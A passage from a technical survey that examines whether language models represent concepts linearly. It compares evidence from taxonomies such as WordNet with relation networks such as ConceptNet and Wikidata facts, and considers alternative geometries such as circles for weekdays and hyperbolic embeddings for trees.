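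These results count against a single "child to parent" operation that works equally well in every domain, but are compatible with a model that represents countries and professions in different subspaces, each with its own linear structure. High accuracy on a new domain is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than successful steering would be, because LHE computes the new domain's parent vectors from examples in that domain.

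Within a domain, both accuracy and steering on Llama 3.1 8B were highest when the low-rank inverse kept about 150–250 of the 4,096 directions. Sakata and colleagues infer that the useful information occupies a relatively small subspace. However, scores would fall at higher ranks even if the model used more directions, because inverting weaker directions amplifies noise. The best rank therefore reflects how many directions LHE can recover reliably, which may be fewer than the model uses. The best rank for accuracy also tended to be higher in hierarchies with more children per parent.

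Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains have similar internal shapes. They used persistent homology, which places a growing ball around each vector and records when the balls join into clusters or form loops. The distance between these records averaged 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline, such as random vectors or nouns from film reviews. But the vectors for the hierarchies had gone through the inverse maps, while the nouns' hidden states came straight from the model, so some of the similarity could come from this shared processing. Shuffled hierarchies run through the same maps would be a better baseline.

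### Moving a city to another country

If a model represents Tokyo as part of a hierarchy, changing its country from Japan to France should also change its region and continent, while changing it to China should change neither. Research on editing facts in a model's weights uses a similar test. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. This was still difficult in *SUIT* (2025), where the best of three editing methods got only 25.7% of the logically implied facts right on a set of 100 edits.

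Sakata and colleagues changed hidden states and left the weights alone. They pushed each city towards a new country, then asked for its country, region and continent in separate prompts, without any push aimed at the region or continent. The solved examples in each prompt showed which level to answer with. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
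| In the same region | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
| On another continent | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

In one successful case, they pushed Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia.

In the last row, the continent surprisingly changed more than twice as often as the country. In Qwen3 14B the difference was even larger, with the country changing in 2% of cases and the continent in 51%. The model therefore can't usually be working out the new continent from the new country. A simpler explanation is that the vector for France already contains something that European places share, so subtracting the vector for Japan and adding the one for France also pushes the representation directly from Asia towards Europe. That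 still fits a hierarchy in which a child's vector contains part of its parent's, but it doesn't require the model to reason from one level to the next. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change spreads step by step.

The high rates for keeping a region or continent overstate how well the pushes work, since a push that does nothing also keeps them. Averaging the children's hidden states gave the weakest pushes of the three methods and kept the right answer slightly more often than LHE. Across all five domains, only 35% of the answers that should have changed in Llama 3.1 8B did so correctly, and in 86% of the failures the push left the model's top choice unchanged. Counting how often all three answers for the same city were right would be more informative, since the separate averages don't show whether the correct country, region and continent belong to the same cities.

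Changes were also slightly more common for entities with more Wikipedia page views, a rough stand-in for how often they appear in training text. The correlations were weak (0.13–0.22), but they suggest that an edit may fail partly because the name is rare in that text.

### Words as sequences of vectors

Valois and colleagues instead represent a word with several tokens as an ordered list of unembedding vectors, one per token. The list is the same in every context. Order matters because the same tokens can form different words. In Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" is "admit", while "mit" followed by "ad" is "mitad", Spanish for "half". Averaging the two vectors would give both words the same representation.

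A frame is a list of linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The Frame Representation Hypothesis is that models encode words as frames. Valois and colleagues found that more than 99% of the words in Open Multilingual WordNet have linearly independent vectors. But a few random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent too, so the result shows that the mathematics applies to these words but reveals little about how the model represents them.

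To compare two words, they match the tokens by position. If the words have k and m tokens, with whitened vectors a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … scaled to length one, their similarity is

ρ = (a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ + …) / √(km)

The sum stops at the end of the shorter word. If a two-token word and a three-token word have dot products of 0.6 and 0.2 in the first two positions, their similarity is 0.8/√6, or about 0.33. Matching by position preserves order, but it can pair the wrong parts. Comparing "dog" with "domestic dog" would match "dog" with "domestic" and ignore the "dog" in "domestic dog".

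A concept is the frame closest to all the words in a synset. The synsets are multilingual, so the Spanish "coche" counts as a word for "car". Valois and colleagues built more than 100,000 concepts this way, compared with the 593 noun synsets that had enough single-token words in Gemma's vocabulary.

Valois and colleagues found that words usually score above zero on their own concept's frame, while random frames score close to zero. But they built the concept frames from these same words, so testing whether the frames generalise would require held-out words. They also don't test whether a parent's frame is orthogonal to the step to its child, so their result extends the vocabulary of WordNet tests more than it tests the hierarchy.

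One method for guiding text uses the frames to choose, from the model's few most likely next tokens, the one that best fits a concept. After "I like", for example, the concept "vegetarian" would favour "fruits" over "beef" and "football". Scores for the chosen concept rose when the method had more tokens to choose from, as expected when tokens are selected by that score. The method selects among the model's likely tokens without changing the computation that produced them, so it can't show that the model uses the concept.

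## Curated taxonomies compared with looser relation networks

WordNet places dogs among canines, mammals and animals, but it has no type of link for the fact that dogs bark or that people keep them in kennels. Relation networks have links for facts like these. ConceptNet, one of the largest free ones, is a graph that joins words and short phrases by labelled links such as PartOf, UsedFor and Causes. It covers much more of what people know about dogs than a taxonomy does, but most of its links lead to weaker predictions about a model's vectors.

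### What ConceptNet contains

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday knowledge from volunteers. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with more than 21 million links between more than 8 million terms. About 1.5 million of the terms are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 terms each. The online dictionary Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million of the links, or about 86%. The rest come from Open Mind Common Sense, online games that collect common knowledge from players, a Japanese dictionary, facts extracted from Wikipedia, a hierarchy called OpenCyc, and the multilingual version of WordNet. Because ConceptNet includes links from WordNet, a test of its "is a kind of" links partly repeats a test of WordNet.

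Each link is a triple with a weight, such as (dog, HasA, tail). The core set has 36 relations. IsA corresponds to WordNet's hypernym link, and others cover parts, uses, causes, abilities, locations and desires. RelatedTo is much vaguer and means only that two terms are related in some way.

Speer and colleagues note that specific relations such as UsedFor mostly connect common words, while rarer words tend to have only general links such as RelatedTo and Synonym. This makes relations hard to compare fairly. If a model seemed to represent UsedFor more linearly than RelatedTo, the difference might just be due to word frequency.

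The weights can make a test less specific. To turn the graph into word vectors, Speer and colleagues added up the weights of all the links between two terms, regardless of which relations the links express. An Antonym link between "hot" and "cold" therefore counts as a connection, just as a Synonym link would. A researcher could also use the weights to drop weak links, but would also have to justify the cutoff.

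Most ConceptNet terms are ambiguous words. "Lead" is a single term for the metal, the front position in a race and a dog's leash. The format can separate nouns from verbs, but version 5.5 makes no finer distinctions. Speer and colleagues consider this an advantage because text is ambiguous too, and terms that match written words are easy to find in text.

In a test of categories, though, ambiguity causes more errors in ConceptNet than in WordNet. WordNet links senses, so the set for "food" includes the word "dog", which can mean a frankfurter, but not "poodle". ConceptNet links the ambiguous words themselves, so a path can lead from "poodle" to "dog" to "food", wrongly placing every breed of dog in the set for "food".

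### Collections of facts

Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia and its sister projects, avoids this problem by giving each item its own identifier, such as Q89 for the fruit apple and Q312 for the company Apple. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) counts over 100 million items, about 23,000 of them classes, and over 11,000 properties that link items to each other or to outside sources. Two of the properties, "subclass of" and "instance of", form a hierarchy that distinguishes kinds from individuals. Most of the others record facts about particular people, places and things.

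Researchers who test language models usually use small extracts from such databases, written as subject-relation-object triples like (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). These collections cover names well, whereas ConceptNet mostly covers ordinary words.

### "Dog" in WordNet and ConceptNet

| | WordNet | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry stands for | seven separate noun senses, one of them the animal | one term for every sense, at most divided into noun and verb |
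| Broader terms | "canine" and "domestic animal", for the animal only | IsA links for any sense, including those from WordNet |
| Narrower terms | boxers, poodles and other kinds of dog | terms with an IsA link to "dog", whatever sense they fit |
| Other knowledge | little | (dog, HasA, tail), and relations for abilities, desires and locations |
| The plural "dogs" | the researcher adds it | a separate term with a FormOf link to "dog" |
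| Other languages | none in the English original | links to terms in other languages |

The two sources also differ in what a missing link means. WordNet's compilers tried to place every noun in the hierarchy, so a noun that isn't under "animal" is probably not an animal. If ConceptNet has no link between "heron" and "feathers", it may be only because no volunteer thought of adding one. Tests of concepts need both positive and negative examples, and a network mostly supplies positive ones.

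### What each source lets a researcher predict

The nested word sets of a taxonomy lead to Park and colleagues' predictions about right angles and about odds that must stay the same. Relations such as UsedFor and PartOf don't come with such sets. For a relation r between subjects s and objects o, the linear representation hypothesis suggests at most one of three patterns:

- an offset, o ≈ s + v<sub>r</sub>, with the same step for every pair
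- a linear map, o ≈ W<sub>r</sub>s + b<sub>r</sub>, with the same matrix and constant for every pair
- a similarity, with a higher cosine between s and o than between unrelated words

An offset v can't represent RelatedTo, because RelatedTo is symmetric. If "dog" plus v gives "bone" and "bone" plus v gives "dog", then 2v = 0 and the offset is zero. A linear map doesn't have this problem, but it returns only one vector for each subject. That suits "capital of", but not UsedFor, which links "knife" to cutting, carving and spreading. A word can be similar to any number of others, but similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "a wheel is part of a car" from "a car is part of a wheel".

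Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a definition that allows several objects for one subject. They call a relation linear if two matrices L and R exist for which

L s + R o = 0

holds for related pairs and for no others. Even so, "part of" can't satisfy the definition exactly. Suppose it holds for wheel and car, wheel and bicycle, and engine and car. Then

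L engine + R bicycle = (L engine + R car) + (L wheel + R bicycle) − (L wheel + R car) = 0

and an engine is part of a bicycle. The same arithmetic defeats linear classifiers that try to recognise hypernym pairs. It holds whatever the vectors are, so a failure of this kind reveals nothing about the model.

This helps explain their results. They expanded the BATS word-pair lists to 100 pairs per relation and measured error as the average squared length of L s + R o over related pairs, scaled so that the squared length is at least 1 for every unrelated pair. Across three sets of word vectors, the error was zero for inflection and word formation, 0.45–0.47 for world knowledge, and 0.81–0.92 for lexical relations. For parts and wholes it was 1.11–1.30, so related pairs were on average no closer to zero than the minimum set for unrelated pairs.

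The zeros aren't strong evidence of linearity either. The word-formation lists have about 125 pairs on average, and a pair of GloVe vectors contains 600 numbers. With so few pairs in so many dimensions, suitable matrices exist for almost any one-to-one pairing, including a random one. A relation's score therefore seems to depend largely on how many partners each word has. Repeating the measurement with shuffled pairs would show how much of the result depends on meaning.

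### Chains that don't carry

"Is a kind of" should hold across any number of links, so the words for "poodle" belong in the sets for "dog" and "mammal". RelatedTo doesn't hold across links in this way. "Dog" is related to "bone", "bone" to "fossil", and "fossil" to "museum", but dogs have little to do with museums. If we built a word set for "dog" by following RelatedTo links, it would soon include much of the vocabulary.

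UsedFor usually links a thing to an activity, as in ConceptNet's example that a net is used for catching fish. Catching fish isn't a broader category of nets, so there is no parent vector to subtract from a child's. The uses of a general kind also don't reliably apply to more specific kinds. A tennis net is a kind of net, but people don't catch fish with it. Some relations do hold across a chain, especially PartOf. For example, a spoke is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a bicycle, so a spoke is part of a bicycle. But a researcher would have to check whether chaining works for each relation separately.

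One can still get categories from a relation network by grouping terms that have the same relation to the same object. For example, all the terms with a UsedFor link to "cutting" form a set, from which one can estimate a concept vector. But the network doesn't guarantee that any two such sets are nested, so one can't use it to predict the angle between their vectors.

Xiong shows how attributes can restore the nesting. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", is a direction with a threshold, and a concept is the region of vectors that pass the thresholds for all the concept's attributes. If "bird" requires feathers and egg-laying, adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region for birds of prey, because an extra requirement can only remove members. ConceptNet's HasProperty, HasA and CapableOf links could provide human labels to replace many of Xiong's GPT-4o labels, although someone would still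 have to check the negative cases.

### Linear maps for 47 relations

Most of the evidence about relations comes from linear maps on hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations, taking six from Wikidata and most of the other factual ones from an existing collection of facts. They kept only the facts the model recalled correctly.

| Type of relation | Relations | Pairs | GPT-J correct | Examples |
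|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country and capital, company and CEO |
| Everyday knowledge | 8 | 374 | 219 | object and broader category, task and tool |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | adjective and superlative |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and gender |

They estimated each map from eight examples, using the averaging method that Sakata and colleagues later adapted for hierarchies. For GPT-J they multiplied W by 2.25, because the averaged slopes underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. Their main measure is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model produce the same next token. They also measured causality by inverting the map to edit the subject's hidden state, then checking whether the intended new object became the model's top answer.

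The map agreed with the model on most subjects for 48% of the relations. Faithfulness averaged 0.59 but varied widely between relations. It was at least 0.84 for capitals and 0.92 for superlatives, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 0.41–0.46 for people's occupations. Adding a constant offset to the hidden state did clearly worse than the full map, so the simplest of the three patterns isn't enough for these relations.

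Linear methods failed on some relations even when the model answered correctly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. Hernandez and colleagues also report that the model departs from the linear map on the relation between tasks and tools, the closest in their set to UsedFor. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

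Causality averaged 0.81 and exceeded faithfulness for almost all relations. An edit only needs to push the hidden state far enough towards the new answer, while a faithful map has to pick the right token from the whole vocabulary. The choice of measure therefore affects how linear a relation appears.

Chanin and colleagues used the same data to find a direction for each combination of a relation and an object, such as "located in France". This turns a relation into a set of categories. On Llama 2 7B, the directions from inverted maps identified the right object with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a support vector machine and 0.70 for the average hidden state of the training subjects. Steering with the directions from inverted maps made the new object more probable than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the support vector machine and 55% for the average hidden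 state.

The method can't test one-to-one relations. Testing a direction for "has the capital Paris", for example, would require a second country with that capital. Chanin and colleagues therefore excluded these relations, which left 39 of the original 47. Their averages cover only relations that sort subjects into groups, which are the ones most like a taxonomy.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a sentence instead of using fixed triples. For example, they ask whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense. They then train a linear probe to predict the model's answer probabilities from the sentence alone. For tense, the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Gemma 2 2B, where zero means a perfect match. The results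 also varied with the layer and the phrasing of the question.

Llama often misjudged whether statements were subjective, but a linear probe on its middle layers could approximately predict its wrong answers. Measures such as faithfulness, which score a map by its agreement with the model, have a practical advantage for noisy networks because a wrong object in the data doesn't lower the map's score. However, they test whether the model's answers are linear in its hidden states, even when those answers differ from the human labels.

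### How often the facts occur together

A linear map works for capitals but not for CEOs. Both relations are one-to-one, so the number of partners each item has can't explain the difference. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text. They took 25 factual relations from the data of Hernandez and colleagues and counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of text. They could do this at eight stages of training for the OLMo models, whose training data are public.

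Average co-occurrence correlated strongly with causality (r = 0.82), more so than subject or object frequency alone. The paper treated causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity and estimated how many co-occurrences a relation needs to reach that threshold.

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

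The thresholds held throughout training, so a relation with enough co-occurrences usually had a good linear map even early on. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size. A threshold applies to the average over a relation, not to each fact. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps.

Stars and their constellations are an exception to the close link between recall and linearity. OLMo 7B answered 84% of these questions correctly, but causality was only 44%, and each star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model must be recalling many of these facts in some way that the linear map doesn't capture. Lee and colleagues list low-frequency relations such as company and CEO under "representation not found", which is more cautious than calling them nonlinear, because a linear map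 that uses other layers or more positions in the text might still exist.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo 3 7B for 28 relations whose subjects are names. They found a weaker link with frequency.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Average subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person and sport | 0.95 | 63.6 |
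| Landmark and continent | 0.92 | 189.4 |
| Country and capital | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Person and occupation | 0.71 | 26.5 |
| Company and headquarters | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Star and constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Country and currency | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Person and father | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Company and CEO | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the objects alone. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82, but the results don't contradict each other because the two groups used different models, correlation coefficients and ways of counting. Merullo and colleagues also predicted causality rather than faithfulness. Still, the lower correlations suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation.

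Rohweder and colleagues found that they could better predict faithfulness from what the model associates with a subject when the prompt doesn't specify the relation. They gave the model neutral prompts such as "France is known for", averaged its slopes over other countries, and applied the result to the hidden state for "France" to rank the whole vocabulary. If "Paris" ranks high, the capital is prominent in the representation of France. Across the 28 relations, this prominence correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

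They also swapped parts of the maps for 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The model itself named all 22 capitals correctly, and the linear map for capitals reproduced 12 of them. When they replaced the matrix W, the part of the map that depends on the country, with the one from the "largest city" map and kept the constant, the map still produced 12 capitals. The constant alone produced none. So the constant seems to carry most of the information specific to capitals, and the matrix may mainly bring out what the model associates with the country. If so, it would be misleading to treat each matrix as the model's representation of one relation.

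If prominence matters this much, a network compiled by volunteers may make models' representations look more linear than they are. People asked for facts about dogs are likely to mention tails and barking, which the model probably associates with dogs too, and unlikely to mention spleens. A fair test would include true facts that people rarely mention.

### Faults in the fact collections

Fact collections also have faults, and some inflate the scores. Faithfulness compares only the first token of an answer. In the relation between people and the universities they attended, OLMo 3 7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match the model's first token without identifying the university. In the list of mothers, 61% of the distinct names share a first token with another name.

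The relations for presidents' birth and election years at first scored a perfect 1.0, because the tokenizer puts a separate space before a number and both the map and the model correctly predicted the space. After Rohweder and colleagues fixed this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. The relation between landmarks and continents also scored high, but Merullo and colleagues dropped it because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so a map that always gave this answer would do well.

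Names can be as ambiguous as ordinary words. The actor Barry Sobel's name seems to evoke the rabbi Henry Sobel in the model, and the star name "rho01 Cnc" evokes computer-controlled machining (CNC). A researcher can tell from the Wikidata identifier which Sobel is meant, but the model receives only the name.

### One test on both kinds of source

No published study seems to have run the same linearity test on both WordNet and ConceptNet. The closest study, by Tětková and colleagues, describes how to collect concepts from WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet, but its main experiments use only the first two. For each concept, they gathered images or texts and trained a linear probe to separate examples from non-examples. The probes were accurate, and concepts had vectors similar to those of their subconcepts. This similarity was found for hierarchical links, so it doesn't show whether concepts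 linked by use or cause also have similar vectors.

Sakata and colleagues applied one method to data from several sources, including Wikidata and WordNet-based data, but all the data were structured as trees. We therefore can't tell from the differences between their domains whether the hypothesis holds better for taxonomies than for networks.

Comparing the separate studies is risky because they measure different things. The WordNet tests mostly use unembedding vectors for single tokens and check angles and held-out words, while the relation tests use hidden states and check whether a linear map reproduces the model's answers. An angle near 90 degrees therefore can't be compared directly with a faithfulness of 0.59. We can still compare how easily each test can fail. Right angles also appear for nonsense categories when the word lists are nested, whereas linear maps fail badly on some relations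 that the model knows well.

A direct comparison would use the same model, layer and method for three sets of links: IsA links from WordNet, IsA links that volunteers contributed to ConceptNet, and links for properties or uses. Words in the three sets should be about equally common and linked to about as many other words. Otherwise, a worse result for ConceptNet could come from rarer words or from relations with many answers. Comparing the two sets of IsA links would show how much the result depends on expert curation, because the relation is the same in both.

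### What networks offer

People know much more about a thing than its place in a hierarchy, so a claim that models represent concepts linearly ought to cover "sharp", "edible" and "useful for cutting" as well as "mammal". A taxonomy of kinds contains little of this information, whereas ConceptNet has relations for properties, uses, causes, prerequisites and the steps of an event. ConceptNet also includes phrases such as "catching fish", although these require tests on hidden states.

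A multilingual relation network could correct a fault in tests based on English WordNet, which count "chien" (French for "dog") as a non-animal word. Using the network's links between translations, a researcher could estimate a vector for "animal" from English words and check whether French and Czech animal words also score as members of the category.

Networks also contain knowledge that word vectors learned from text alone seem to lack. Speer and colleagues combined ConceptNet with two sets of such vectors. Their system correctly answered 56.1% of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, more than other systems based on word vectors. This shows that the network is useful, but not that models represent its relations linearly. The method pulls the vectors of linked words towards each other, so it would be circular to use ConceptNet to test whether linked words have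 similar combined vectors.

The greatest advantage of relation data may be that they have produced clear failures of the linear hypothesis. A hypothesis about all features needs to be tested on features that weren't chosen because they fit it. The relations also vary widely in frequency, number of answers and prominence, which has helped researchers investigate when linear maps appear. This is hard to do with only one kind of link.

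### Which source for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable source | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Testing right angles between a category and its subcategories | WordNet or another taxonomy | estimate parent and child from separate words, and compare with sham subcategories |
| Testing whether adding "animal" leaves "dog" against "cat" unchanged | WordNet or another taxonomy | remove ambiguous words |
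| Testing one linear map per relation | Wikidata-style facts | score whole answers and match relations for frequency |
| Testing categories of people, places and organisations | Wikidata-style facts with one parent per entry | check which person or place the model associates with the name |
| Testing properties, abilities and uses | ConceptNet's specific relations | check the negative examples by hand |
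| Testing whether a concept vector works across languages | ConceptNet or multilingual WordNet | watch for words with different meanings in two languages |
| Comparing the similarity of vectors with human associations | ConceptNet, including RelatedTo | draw no conclusions about direction or hierarchy |
| Looking for counterexamples to linearity | Wikidata-style facts, especially rare ones | use only facts that the model recalls correctly |

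## Whether the tests can tell linear structure from other geometry

When a linear map fails, as it does for the relation between companies and their CEOs, we still don't know how the model stores the facts. A success can be just as ambiguous, because vectors can pass a linear test and still have structure the test can't detect. To learn more, a researcher has to specify an alternative geometry and find a measurement on which it differs from the linear one.

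Some evidence supports several alternatives to linear structure. Lee and colleagues list circles for days and months, spirals for the periodic table and for the numbers in two-digit addition, and, in an older type of network, concentric layers for a token's position. For hierarchies, the obvious alternative is curved space, where trees fit into very few dimensions.

### Circles of days and months

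Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into features that vary independently or into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they vary independently. Dog breeds are reducible because a dog has only one breed, so each breed can be a separate feature that is active when the others aren't. Separate corners for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are reducible for the same reason, but a circle is irreducible.

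They searched with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which it learns by minimising

‖x − D ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, E is a matrix that computes how much of each to use, and ReLU replaces negative amounts with zero. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of dictionary vectors in use, though in practice a smoother penalty replaces the count.

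A circle shows up in such a dictionary as many vectors spaced around it, each similar to its neighbours. The autoencoder is penalised for each vector it uses, so it learns these rather than two vectors that span the circle's plane, which it would have to use together each time. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them.

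Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state at the day's token to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day. To intervene, they substituted another day's point and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did.

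GPT-2 also represents the days of the week as a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to answer the questions reliably. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites research in which a model represents cyclic concepts as circles but doesn't use those circles for the computation.

### Why yes-or-no labels miss a circle

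Weekday names can lie on a circle and still pass the hierarchy tests, which don't detect the circle. Suppose the seven names share a direction for "day of the week" and differ only in their positions on a circle at right angles to it. They pass because all seven have the same score on the "day" vector and the step from "day" to "Monday" is at right angles to "day".

The natural alternative is a simplex, the shape that Park and colleagues derive for categories that exclude each other. In its most regular form, every day is equally similar to every other. Measured from the centre of each shape, the cosines between days are:

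| Days apart | Circle | Regular simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| Average | −0.17 | −0.17 |

An average over siblings is the same for both shapes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare individual pairs and know which days are neighbours. A taxonomy can list Monday and Thursday as siblings, but "is a kind of" links don't put siblings in order.

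Training a separate linear probe for each day of the week doesn't distinguish linear structure from a circle either. A straight line can separate any single day on the circle from the rest, so all seven probes succeed. No line in the plane of the circle can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, but a linear probe on the full hidden states can almost always do so. Those states have thousands of dimensions in which the day names differ in other ways, and with only seven points, some linear rule will almost always fit the labels.

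A circle and a simplex also differ in the probabilities they allow. Suppose the unembedding vectors for the days differed only by their positions on a circle. If a hidden state gave "Monday" and "Wednesday" the same positive score s, "Tuesday" would score higher, at 1.6s. If s were negative, "Tuesday" would score lowest, but the other four days would all score higher than "Monday" and "Wednesday". The two highest scores always go to neighbouring days, so the model could never make Monday and Wednesday the two most likely days, even after reading that a class meets on them. A simplex would allow that prediction. A model that handles such sentences must use more than the circle at its last layer.

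The tests by Park and colleagues probably never examined whether days of the week or months have a linear structure or some other geometry, because they required at least fifty words per concept. With four forms of each name, the seven days of the week give at most 28 words and the twelve months at most 48, not counting abbreviations.

### A ring or seven points

A circle could represent time continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the hidden state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

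Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The times shifted the representation of the day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the representation of the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

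When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to one day's spoke, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, different contexts mostly moved all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common movement, the days formed seven separate clusters.

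They also moved the representation around the ring at constant speed in layer 2. The model's later hidden states and output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. They caution that the model's scores for the weekday tokens contribute much, but not all, of this pattern. Days are also discrete, so the result may not extend to a continuous concept such as colour.

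The days of the week thus behave more like ordinary categories than a smooth ring would suggest, but they are still in calendar order, which we can't predict from a hierarchy of kinds. Steering along a curve drawn through category vectors is also riskier than it looks, because the points between those vectors may not represent anything.

### Trees in curved space

Trees grow too quickly to fit in a flat plane without crowding. If every node has two children, there are 1,024 nodes ten levels below the root. If each level sits on a circle one unit outside the previous one, those nodes share a circle of radius 10. Its circumference is about 63, which leaves a gap of about 0.06 between neighbours along the circle. The hyperbolic plane has constant negative curvature, and when that curvature is −1, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh r. At radius 10 that is about 69,000, which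 leaves a gap of about 68.

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used this property to store WordNet. They placed each noun inside a ball of radius one, where the distance between points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] )

Distances grow rapidly near the edge because the denominator approaches zero. For example, the points (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.99) are each 5.29 from the centre and 9.89 from each other. The direct route is 93% as long as the route through the centre, compared with 71% in flat space. Distances in a tree are similar, because the only route between two leaves passes through their common ancestor. Broad concepts can therefore sit near the centre and narrow ones near the edge.

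Nickel and Kiela trained vectors on 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its direct or indirect hypernyms. They checked whether each noun was closer to its hypernyms than to other nouns. Average precision, where 100% means a perfect ranking, was 82.3% for five-dimensional hyperbolic vectors and 16.8% for 200-dimensional Euclidean vectors.

The flat vectors had an unfair handicap. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with the original code and got very different results for them:

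| Dimensions | Flat, original | Flat, rerun | Hyperbolic, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 85.6% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 11.2% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 14.0% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 200 | 16.8% | 92.2% | 89.3% |

When Bansal and Benton forced the flat vectors to have a length of at most one, as hyperbolic vectors must, they got scores close to the original ones. They suspect the original experiment had the same restriction. Nickel and Kiela said a form of regularisation may have hurt their own flat vectors. Bansal and Benton didn't repeat a second experiment, on predicting held-out links, where hyperbolic vectors had also done much better.

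Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the model doesn't need curved space to hold one taxonomy, though a compact format might still help because it has to store a great deal besides WordNet. But both experiments trained vectors on WordNet itself, so they show what a space can hold, not what a model learns from text. The models surveyed in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) don't show what an ordinary model learns either, because researchers built or fine-tuned them to use hyperbolic geometry.

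Squared distances in flat space can also match tree distances exactly if each link adds a new step of length one at right angles to all the others. In the seven-word organism tree, "flower" and "bird" are four links apart and differ by four such steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is 4. This takes one dimension per link, although nearly orthogonal steps use fewer dimensions and introduce small errors. Lee and colleagues mention a related 2019 finding by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who used a linear probe to recover distances in the grammatical structure of sentences.

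Many of the measurements in WordNet tests can't distinguish linear from hyperbolic geometry. Narrow concepts lie farther from the center of the hyperbolic ball than broad ones, and concept vectors also get longer further down the hierarchy in Park and colleagues' linear theory. A linear probe for "mammal" could work in either space too, because the members of a branch can gather near one part of the ball's edge, where a flat boundary can separate them from other concepts.

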